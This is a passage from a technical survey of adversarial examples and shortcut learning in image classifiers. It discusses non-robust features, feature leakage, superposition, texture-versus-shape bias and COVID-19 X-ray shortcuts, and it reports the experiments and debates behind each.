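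One of the critics, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was only copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't simply be recovering the old one's weights. They agreed that it copies *features*, but said this would help with ordinary photographs only if the features were useful there. They compared the experiment to training a second network on the labels of a moderately accurate one that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog". The second network would learn to connect green with frogs, and so would classify some real frogs correctly.

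### Why the same change can fool two networks

If fragile patterns are in the data, separate networks should learn many of the same ones. In the artificial case, any accurate classifier trained on its own sample of pictures will give weight to the same thousand weak pixels, so moving those pixels will fool all of them. This can explain transfer even between networks with different designs.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and measuring each design's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained each design normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that were more accurate after training on the fixed-target pictures were also easier to fool when trained normally. Five designs are not many, but a version of the test with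 targeted attacks gave the same pattern.

Real patterns that people cannot see don't explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built some that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs".

### Did visible patterns leak into the changes?

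The random-target experiment has a weakness, because a new network could still learn an ordinary, visible pattern from the attacked pictures. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes any connection between the feature and the new labels. But the attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture newly labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture newly labelled "dog", which creates a faint correlation in the right direction.

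*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measures the effect of this leakage. Goh took ten robust features from an adversarially trained linear classifier and used only those to train a new linear classifier on the random-target pictures. It classified 23.5 per cent of CIFAR-10's ordinary test photographs correctly. That is a minimum, since more complex robust features could leak too. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent, but Goh compares his result with 88 per cent, which is the figure for restricted ImageNet. Leakage could therefore explain a larger share of the random-target result than his comparison suggests.

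With the fixed-target pictures, Goh's classifier got 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, because a cat feature moved from +1 to +0.9 still indicates a cat, and in this dataset that is the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues said they designed the fixed-target version partly to deal with this problem, and Goh agreed that fragile patterns plausibly explain most of that version's result. The fixed-target result of 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 per cent.

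In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a problem with the definition of a useful non-robust feature. The example adds ten times an unrelated pixel, which normally varies by only about 0.01, to the reliable pixel from the artificial case. On ordinary pictures the total still predicts the label well, because the unrelated pixel contributes only about 0.1. An attacker who moves that pixel by 0.2 changes the total by 2, enough to reverse its sign. The total therefore meets the definition, even though all its predictive power comes from the robust pixel and the unrelated pixel only makes it fragile.

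Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures could not produce the fixed-target result. With a mixture, the attack would flip only the useless part, the useful part would still point to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than their definition expresses, but nobody in the exchange had a definition that expressed it.

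### Invisible, or just very small?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of the fragile patterns are small pieces of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A person sees the nose as part of the dog's shape but wouldn't notice if an attacker slightly altered its texture.

To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on the altered, relabelled pictures and tested them on *robustified* ones, where only robust features should predict the label. If the fragile patterns were independent of the visible ones, a network trained with random targets should do no better than chance, and one trained with fixed targets should do worse than chance. On a robustified CIFAR-10 test set, the two networks scored 23.4 and 14.3 per cent respectively, against 10 per cent for guessing. The fixed-target network's margin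 over guessing is small, but it is in the direction they predicted.

Their networks also did much worse on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs than those of Ilyas and colleagues. They classified 46.8 per cent correctly with random targets and 21.9 per cent with fixed targets, compared with 63.3 and 43.7 per cent. Fragile patterns were still useful, but how useful they are seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

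### Other ways of learning from pictures

Li and colleagues made a more serious objection. They argued that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. If an attacker stamps the same meaningless mark on every training picture of a dog, the mark becomes useful for predicting "dog", but a network learns little about dogs from it.

They tried three ways to train a network on unlabelled pictures. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar activations to two modified copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They used each method on datasets filtered as Ilyas and colleagues had filtered theirs, to keep either robust features or the features of an ordinary network. Then they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy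 by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, not "real" features.

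Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. A picture in the non-robust dataset looks like a random starting picture with a faint pattern added. A network must use the faint pattern to predict the labels, because nothing else predicts them. Without labels to predict, a network may mostly learn about the starting picture.

The original claim was only that the patterns help to predict labels on ordinary photographs, and the objection doesn't refute that. It does weaken the comparison between these patterns and ears or tails. Ears and tails are useful for many purposes, including filling in a missing part of a picture of a dog. Li and colleagues found no sign that the fragile patterns are useful for nearly as many.

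### Medical images and unaltered photographs

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, with changes of up to 4/255. Networks trained only on the altered images reached 59.24 per cent accuracy on PathMNIST (tissue images, 11 per cent by guessing) and 81.62 per cent on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays, 50 per cent by guessing). The replication had no fixed-target version, so leakage of the kind that Goh measured could account for some of this accuracy.

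The same experiments compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on normal test images and on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar effects. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network scored 88.55 per cent on normal images and 24.89 per cent on degraded ones, while the adversarially trained network scored 76.08 and 45.78 per cent. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the ordinary network scored 82.90 and 27.72 per cent, and the adversarially trained one 72.60 and 60.90 per cent. PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, where the adversarially trained network had no advantage on degraded images. All the degradation was artificial, and training on similarly degraded images might have narrowed the gap. Still, the results suggest that patterns that improve performance on images like the training data can worsen it on other images, even without an attack.

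Fragile patterns may also mislead networks on ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0 per cent of them, and the adversarially trained one alone was right on 4.3 per cent. Removing fine detail from the pictures in that 4.3 per cent corrected the ordinary network's answer for 31.8 per cent of them. That figure is hard to interpret because the network had got all of these pictures wrong, so no change to them could have lowered its score.

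When Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a misclassified picture with the coarse content of another, the wrong answer carried over in only 0.17 per cent of cases, so the fine detail rarely produced that answer by itself. Trimming 2 per cent from the pictures' edges removed 738 of the original 2,140 pictures from the smaller group and brought in 873 new ones. The groups for different network designs typically shared less than 15 per cent of the pictures in either group. Which photographs a network gets wrong in this way therefore depends a great deal on the network, even if the fragile patterns themselves come from the data.

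### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. For example, people can understand the explanation that a network responds to muzzles and floppy ears, but it omits other patterns that raise the dog score. A full account of how every pixel affects the score would include those patterns, but nobody could understand it. Methods that adjust an explanation until it looks reasonable may hide patterns that the network uses.

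Their remedy is to change the training. Results from Tsipras and colleagues give some support for this. When they plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss, the plots matched what people see in the picture much better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

The conclusion goes further than the experiments. People can't see the fragile patterns in an altered picture, but they might still be able to describe them. If Springer and colleagues are right, "the fine texture of a dog's nose" may accurately describe some of them, and people can easily understand that description. The experiments also don't measure how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns. They show that fragile patterns alone are enough for 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training, which discourages their use, still gives 90.8 per cent. On most ordinary photographs, either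 fragile or robust patterns might lead to the right answer. Engstrom and colleagues themselves say they haven't shown that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them.

The experiments also don't show that "dog" is the wrong kind of label for a dog unit. A pattern that helps to classify real photographs of dogs is evidence of dogs, at least in that source of photographs, so a unit that responds to it is responding to something connected with dogs. The connection is unknown. Some of the patterns could come from fur, and others from the cameras or image processing that happened to go with dog pictures in one collection. Networks trained on the altered pictures also reached 44 per cent accuracy with fixed targets and 55 per cent with random targets on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set of new photographs. The patterns are therefore unlikely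 to be peculiar to the original test pictures, but these results don't show whether a given pattern comes from fur or from cameras.

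## Are some adversarial examples faults of one particular network?

Patterns that correlate with dogs in a collection of photographs can't explain every altered picture that activates a dog unit. Some alterations may work only because of an accident in one network's weights. The difference affects how people can describe what the unit responds to. If a pattern is in the data, many networks trained on that data will learn it, and people can refer to it even if they can't see it, for example as "the fine detail that correlates with dogs in CIFAR-10". If an alteration works only because of an accident in one network's weights, there is no such pattern in the photographs to refer to, and people can say only that this network gives a high dog score to this array of pixels.

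### Altered pictures that fool only one network

An ordinary attack changes the pixels in whatever direction lowers the loss for the target label. If the target is "plane", that may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted attacks that got no such help from the data. He trained ten extra networks with the same design and training pictures as the attacked network, but with different random starting weights. His attack looks for the picture x′, within the usual limit, that minimises

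L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten extra networks.

Here f is the attacked network, t is the target label and y is the correct label. The sum is low only if f gives the wrong answer while the extra networks still give the right one. A bluer picture would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the search avoids that change.

Nakkiran tested the altered pictures on a newly trained network that was not one of the ten. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target experiment, in which a new network learns from altered pictures that all look mislabelled.

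| Attack | Limit | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the pictures, correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 per number | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255 per number | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary | length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

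Under the shifted labels, training pictures that visibly showed a deer were labeled "dog". A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels and learned almost nothing else, so it did worse than guessing on the correct labels.

The search penalises anything that ten other networks respond to, so it isn't surprising that these pictures don't fool other networks and aren't useful as training data. More surprisingly, the attack still works 98.6 per cent of the time, which means there are plenty of ways to fool the network under attack without using the patterns it shares with the others.

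Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result and said it supported their view. Nakkiran's pictures don't fool other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Both findings fit the trend line from the group's earlier comparison of five network designs. The result also does not contradict their main thesis, that removing such faults would not get rid of adversarial examples.

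### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile patterns to learn. Every picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A rule that checks whether the average brightness is above zero would give the same answer even if every pixel changed by almost 0.9.

He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9 per cent of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after a single pass through the training data. He argues that it first learns the sensible rule and later has to fit roughly a thousand wrong labels. To do that, it must give opposite answers to nearly identical pictures, so its score has to change steeply over short distances.

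Engstrom and colleagues noted that standard networks become vulnerable on this dataset only if it has wrong labels or they overfit, that is, fit accidents of the training sample. The data therefore helps to cause the fault, even though no fragile pattern in it predicts the label.

### How often do ordinary attacks use such faults?

Nakkiran's attack looks for faults on purpose. Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often ordinary attacks exploit them. For each attacked network they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' probabilities. They then compared this average for the original picture x and the altered picture x′:

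JSΔ = (distance between the averages for x and x′) ÷ (typical distance between ordinary pictures with the same two labels).

The distance is Jensen–Shannon, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose an attack makes a network classify an image of a cat as a dog. A value near 1 means the four other networks' outputs changed about as much as they would between a real cat and a real dog. A value near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, so the alteration exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

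Crawford and colleagues tested whether the measure picks out a real difference by using the random changes they had applied to pictures during training: flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. Such training encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes, so an attack that uses those patterns should survive them too. The researchers altered pictures with a limit of 16/255 and then applied the random changes. The network still gave the target label to 95.1 per cent of the pictures altered by ordinary attacks, but to only 3.9 per cent of those altered by Nakkiran's method. It gave 85.7 per cent of the latter their original, correct label.

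The mix depends strongly on how large a change the attacker may make. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that have a value below 0.05 and so are very likely to be faults of the single network. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the *weights* change slightly.

| Limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
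|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, almost every successful ordinary attack also moves the other networks. Nakkiran's search found a fault for nearly every picture at the same limit, so faults aren't rare there, but an ordinary search allowed changes that large ends up using shared patterns instead. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the share of successful attacks that didn't move the other networks also fell as the limit grew, from 22.3 per cent at 3/255 to 0.6 per cent at 8/255.

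Sharpness-aware training removed most of the single-network faults, but the average change needed to move the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 in adversarially trained networks. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

Li and colleagues had found that training on "robustified" pictures gives little protection against strong attacks, and Crawford and colleagues also looked into why. Under attacks of size 8/255, their network trained on such pictures was right only 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained one. Only 6.4 per cent of the successful attacks had a value below 0.05, so single-network faults explain little of the gap. The network had mostly gone back to using fragile patterns that other networks also use.

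The researchers think faults and shared patterns probably lie on a spectrum, so any cut-off between them is partly arbitrary. Another problem is that the four other networks have the same design as the attacked one, so a weakness that comes from the design would affect all of them and look like a pattern in the data. Such weaknesses are a real possibility, because Sabour and colleagues' attack on hidden layers worked about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

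### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition could cause weaknesses that depend on both the data and the weights. A network is in superposition if it stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as fur, that the network represents by a direction in the layer's activations.

Take a layer with only two neurons, so that its activations are a point on a flat sheet, and suppose that it has to store fur, wheels and feathers. Three directions can't all be at right angles on a sheet, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

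fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), feathers = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the results. A picture with only fur puts the activations at (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for fur and −0.5 each for wheels and feathers. Setting negative readings to zero removes the two false ones, so every reading is correct when features appear one at a time. If wheels and feathers appear together, each gets a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. This effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference.

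Before negative values become zero, the reading for fur is

fur − 0.5 × wheels − 0.5 × feathers.

An attacker can therefore raise the fur reading without adding any fur, by making the picture slightly less wheel-like and less feather-like. If the total length of the change to the three features is at most ε, the best attack raises the reading by √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) × ε, or about 1.22ε. In a layer with three dimensions, the best attack could raise it by only ε. When *n* features are spread evenly over *m* dimensions, the factor is √(n/m), which is about 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

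*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. The experimenters gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network gains more from storing them than it loses through interference.

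### What toy networks show

In these small networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations that don't involve superposition already existed.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing superposition affects vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it, but dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined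 closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Some robust networks resisted attack better than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) used a toy task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so it can be recomputed after an attack. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability, at least in this setting.

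To test whether attacks on one network also fool another, they trained networks from different random starting weights on three versions of the data. When the features occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs, 33 per cent did. When a single overall pattern governed which features occurred together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Regularities in the data can therefore make separate networks share a weakness, even though the interference arises inside each network.

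### What image classifiers show

Nobody has a method for adding or removing superposition in a full-sized network without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested only whether making such a network more robust reduces its superposition. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a long learned list. The more robust the classifier, the smaller the error in rebuilding its activations. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation.

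A robust network's activations could simply be more regular and so easier to reconstruct. Results from sparse autoencoders also need to be interpreted carefully. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

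Gorton and Lewis found more direct signs of interference by counting the autoencoder's active features. At the last stage of ResNet-18, the average count rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 for pictures altered by projected gradient descent. That fits the idea that an attack activates many unrelated features at once. But the average was only 128 for pictures altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method, so not every attack causes such an increase.

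Stevinson and colleagues worked with vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output scores. When they altered a picture of a truck to make the network classify it as a car, the change also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". They predicted such side effects from the angles between the directions the network uses for the classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

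The strong result comes from an unusual network, whose two-dimensional layer cut accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 89.3 to 58.7 per cent. An ordinary ten-class network has far more than ten dimensions before its output and is still easy to fool, so interference between classes at that point can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more for ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 scores from 512 dimensions, so its class directions have to overlap. Interference in earlier layers could matter in both cases, but measuring it requires finding the features first. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

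### Putting fragile patterns and superposition together

Superposition and non-robust features can together help explain adversarial examples. Photographs contain many weak patterns that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using as many of them as it can, and a network with fewer dimensions than patterns has to store them in overlapping directions. An attacker can exploit both the weakness of each pattern and the overlap between them.

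In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested one link in this chain, again in a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty of the features were strong and 70 were weak, with values a thirtieth as large. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes fragile features not worth storing, so the network has fewer features to fit into its dimensions.

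The set-up almost guarantees this outcome, so the exact match is less impressive than it seems. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which under the paper's settings is several times the largest value a weak feature can have. The toy network also only reconstructs its input, so its weak features do not predict a label. The result shows that the chain can work, but nobody has yet traced it in an image classifier.

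The two ideas differ over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the pixels, and its robustness depends on that function, the data and the allowed changes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same property of a picture could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the direction that represents it overlaps with others that affect the answer. If they are right, a list of the fragile patterns in a dataset would not be enough to predict which ones an attacker could use against a given network.

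The superposition account also has to explain why networks trained on pictures that look mislabelled can learn to classify real photographs. A new network could not learn this from purely accidental interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine features that are useful in themselves. This is more plausible because Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks put features that never occur together in opposite directions. If real networks do the same with fur and wheels, making a picture less wheel-like increases the activation of the fur feature, and the absence of wheels is weak evidence of an animal.

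### Unaltered photographs that one network misreads

Fine detail can also mislead a network that nobody has attacked. The best evidence comes from the ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. In the six main comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made in October 2026, these photographs made up 4.3 to 5.0 per cent of the test set, with ResNet-50 at the low end.

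The filter corrected 31.8 per cent of the ordinary ResNet-50's answers in this group, and it also made 14.9 per cent of the network's answers wrong on photographs that both networks had got right. Some of the corrections may therefore only show that filtering changes answers in general. But a network whose answer changed at random would not often pick the right one of 1,000 labels, so the fine detail probably did mislead the ResNet-50 in many of these cases.

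When the detail was joined to the coarse content of other photographs, it carried the wrong answer over only 0.17 per cent of the time. Putting a photograph's own detail back by the same method restored the wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of cases, so the cutting and joining does not explain the low figure. The test was demanding, because the detail had to overcome the coarse content of a photograph that both networks classified correctly. The result is still evidence against the idea that these photographs contain a patch of texture that makes the network answer "dog" wherever it appears. The researchers conclude that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the shapes in its own picture.

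Different network designs mostly misread different photographs. Zhang and colleagues also kept the same ordinary network and changed only the strength of the adversarial training in the comparison network. Even then, only 40 to 47 per cent of the photographs in each resulting group were also in the other. Whether a photograph belongs to the group therefore depends on the photograph, the network that misreads it and the comparison network.

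### Data, weights or the pairing

A useful fragile pattern is a property of the data. It helps predict "dog" in a particular source of photographs whether or not a given network uses it, and a newly trained network can learn it from those photographs. Attacks at the usual limits mostly exploit patterns that separate networks share. The fixed-target experiment is the best reason to think that many of these patterns are in the data and don't merely come from the networks' common design.

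Nakkiran's altered pictures fool the attacked network because of its particular weights. An exact copy of that network would give the same wrong answers, but a new network with the same design and training pictures hardly ever does. Judging these answers wrong still requires the label that people gave to the original photograph, which is not part of the weights.

Superposition depends on both the data and the weights. The data determines which features are worth storing and which of them occur together, while the weights determine where each feature is stored and what it interferes with. Whether one of Zhang and colleagues' photographs is misclassified likewise depends on both the picture and the network. A person could find nothing wrong with such a photograph, and another network, or sometimes the same network after a small crop, classifies it correctly.

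## What has a classifier learned when the background predicts the label?

People can easily see some of the patterns that mislead a classifier. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a network can lower its loss by detecting grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that may label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions.

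### Four sets of decision rules

A decision rule gives an answer for every possible picture. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

1. all possible rules, including useless ones
2. rules that give the right answers for the training pictures
3. rules that also do well on new pictures from the same source
4. rules that also do well on pictures from other sources, as people intended

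A rule that memorises the training pictures fails on new ones, whereas a shortcut does well on new pictures from the same source and fails on pictures from elsewhere. The usual test can't reveal a shortcut because it uses new pictures from the same source.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in one of the other two corners. The shapes can be told apart in at least three ways, by outline, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple network learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other corners. A convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use.

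Nothing in the training pictures shows that a classifier should identify a cow by its outline. People decide that, and they also decide where the classifier has to work. Suppose a classifier identifies cows by the grass around them. If people used an exact copy only in places where every cow stands on grass and no other animal does, its rule would never fail. Whether the rule is a shortcut therefore depends on which features people want the classifier to rely on and where they use it, as well as on the network itself.

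### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand, so the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the best rule based on the animal's shape is right 92 per cent of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Training favours the grass rule because it makes fewer mistakes. If someone then swaps the backgrounds, so that 95 per cent of the cows stand on sand and 95 per cent of the camels on grass, the grass rule is right 5 per cent of the time and the shape rule is still right 92 per cent.

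A network can also use both clues. If cows and camels are equally common and the two rules make their mistakes independently, the best combination is

cow score = 2.94 × background + 2.44 × shape.

Here background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and shape is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the clue is right, which are 95 to 5 for the background and 92 to 8 for the shape. A positive score means "cow".

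| Rule | Correct, training backgrounds | Average loss in training | Correct, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 95% | 0.20 | 5% |
| Shape only | 92% | 0.28 | 92% |
| Both | 95% | 0.11 | 5% |

Using both clues gives the lowest loss, so training should favour a rule that combines them. But the background has the larger weight and determines the answer whenever the clues conflict, so the combined rule gives the same answers as the grass rule. The two rules differ only in the probabilities they assign. For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the grass rule gives "cow" a probability of 5 per cent and the combined rule gives it 38 per cent. Someone who saw only the answers might wrongly conclude that the animal had no effect on the network's output.

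### A cat with an elephant's skin

For several years, the best-known evidence about what classifiers use came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another. In their most famous example, a ResNet-50 looked at a cat with an elephant's skin and gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent. They showed people and networks 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and the ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time.

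They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The same network design could therefore learn to favour either texture or shape, depending on the training pictures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several problems with the conflict test. The repainting carried over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. It also spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gave networks more evidence for texture than for shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. And a network can follow one clue when two conflict but still need the other. In the cow example, the network follows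 the background in every conflict, although shape also lowers the loss.

The researchers weakened one clue at a time instead of setting clues against each other. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 pictures from 16 categories. A ResNet-50 classified most of these pictures very confidently. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

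| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (a transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the squares leaves the texture inside each one intact. If the basic ResNet-50 relied only on texture, a 6 × 6 shuffle should have had little effect, but the network's accuracy fell by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (contours and parts of objects) and that better training makes them less dependent on it.

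The method also has weaknesses. Smoothing removes only some of the texture, and shuffling creates artificial straight edges that might cause errors on their own. Some modern training recipes alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffle, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar images.

In 2018, standard networks shown pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another usually gave the label of the texture. That finding still stands, but the wider claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture does not. The finding is consistent with networks depending more on small pieces of a picture than people do. Another network could use only patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they were arranged, and still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time.

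The features a classifier relies on also depend on the subject of the pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of image, it relied most on shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images, and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 X-rays of patients who had it, collected from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.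 This "worst-case confounding" lets a network learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease, according to the researchers' department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021).

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on a dataset drawn entirely from the Valencia region also did well on new X-rays from their own sources and badly on the first dataset, although the researchers had expected fewer problems with the Valencia dataset.

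The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop, and the results supported neither. Simpler models did no better, which suggests that the drop didn't happen because complex networks are especially prone to shortcuts. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which suggests that it didn't come from a difference in how the two collections defined the disease.

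DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the networks' answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters placed on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side. The markers differed in style between the two sources.

The researchers then changed these details by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they put the marker from the positive image onto the negative one, which multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Putting the negative image's marker onto the positive one divided that image's odds by about 280. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in images from the positive source, multiplied the odds by about 700.

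The networks may also have learned something about the disease. The researchers trained a separate system to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. To make an X-ray look positive, it changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does. The X-rays therefore contained real signs of the disease that the networks could have learned.

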